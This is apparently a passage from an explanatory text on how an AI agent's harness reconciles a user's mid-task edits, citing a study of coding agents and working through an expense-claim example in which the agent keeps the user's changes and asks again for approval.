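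3. It works out who made each change. Its own log shows what the agent did, and the application may have calculated some values by itself. It should treat everything else as the user's.
4. The agent keeps the user's changes. The harness can enforce this by refusing to let the agent overwrite a value the user entered, unless the user agrees.
5. The agent revises its plan. It drops steps the user has already done and repeats any work that used an old value, such as the route in the map task.
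6. It asks the user if the changes suggest that the goal itself is different.

The harness can do the first three steps without calling the model, so they take little time. The fifth and sixth need judgment, and the model's history can interfere with it. Huang and colleagues gave five coding agents a notice that something had changed, then a fresh reading of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Removing the old conversation brought the largest gain for four of the five. Together the three measures raised the score for succeeding both with and without the change by 6 to 9 points, but only to between 11% and 18%, so the agents were still unreliable.

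A harness should keep the user's original request and preferences when it trims the history. It can replace old screenshots with a short list of current values.

Suppose an agent is filling in a claim for a business trip, and the user has agreed that it may submit the claim for 358 euros. The user then takes over for two minutes and hands the form back. The harness finds these differences:

| Field | At takeover | At handback | Who changed it | What the agent does |
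|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 48 | 84 | User | Keeps 84 |
| Hotel | 310 | 310 | Nobody | Nothing |
| Meals | Empty | 42 | User | Drops its plan to fill this in |
| Total | 358 | 436 | Website | Uses 436 from now on |
| Purpose | Training | Client visit | User | Asks |

If the taxi receipt shows 48, the agent should mention the discrepancy without changing the field back, because the user may have taken a second taxi and not yet uploaded the receipt. The agent also has to correct anything it wrote earlier with the old total, such as a draft email to the user's manager.

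The new purpose could be a correction, or it could mean that a client should pay for the trip, in which case the company may want the claim on another form. The user's approval no longer holds, since it was for 358 euros and a training course. The agent can settle both points with one question: "The claim is now 436 euros for a client visit, and the taxi receipt shows 48, not 84. Should I submit it on this form?"

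Because of the comparison, the user has to think about only the points that are still open. Without it, the agent would have had to either submit a claim the user had not approved in that form or ask the user to go through every field again.
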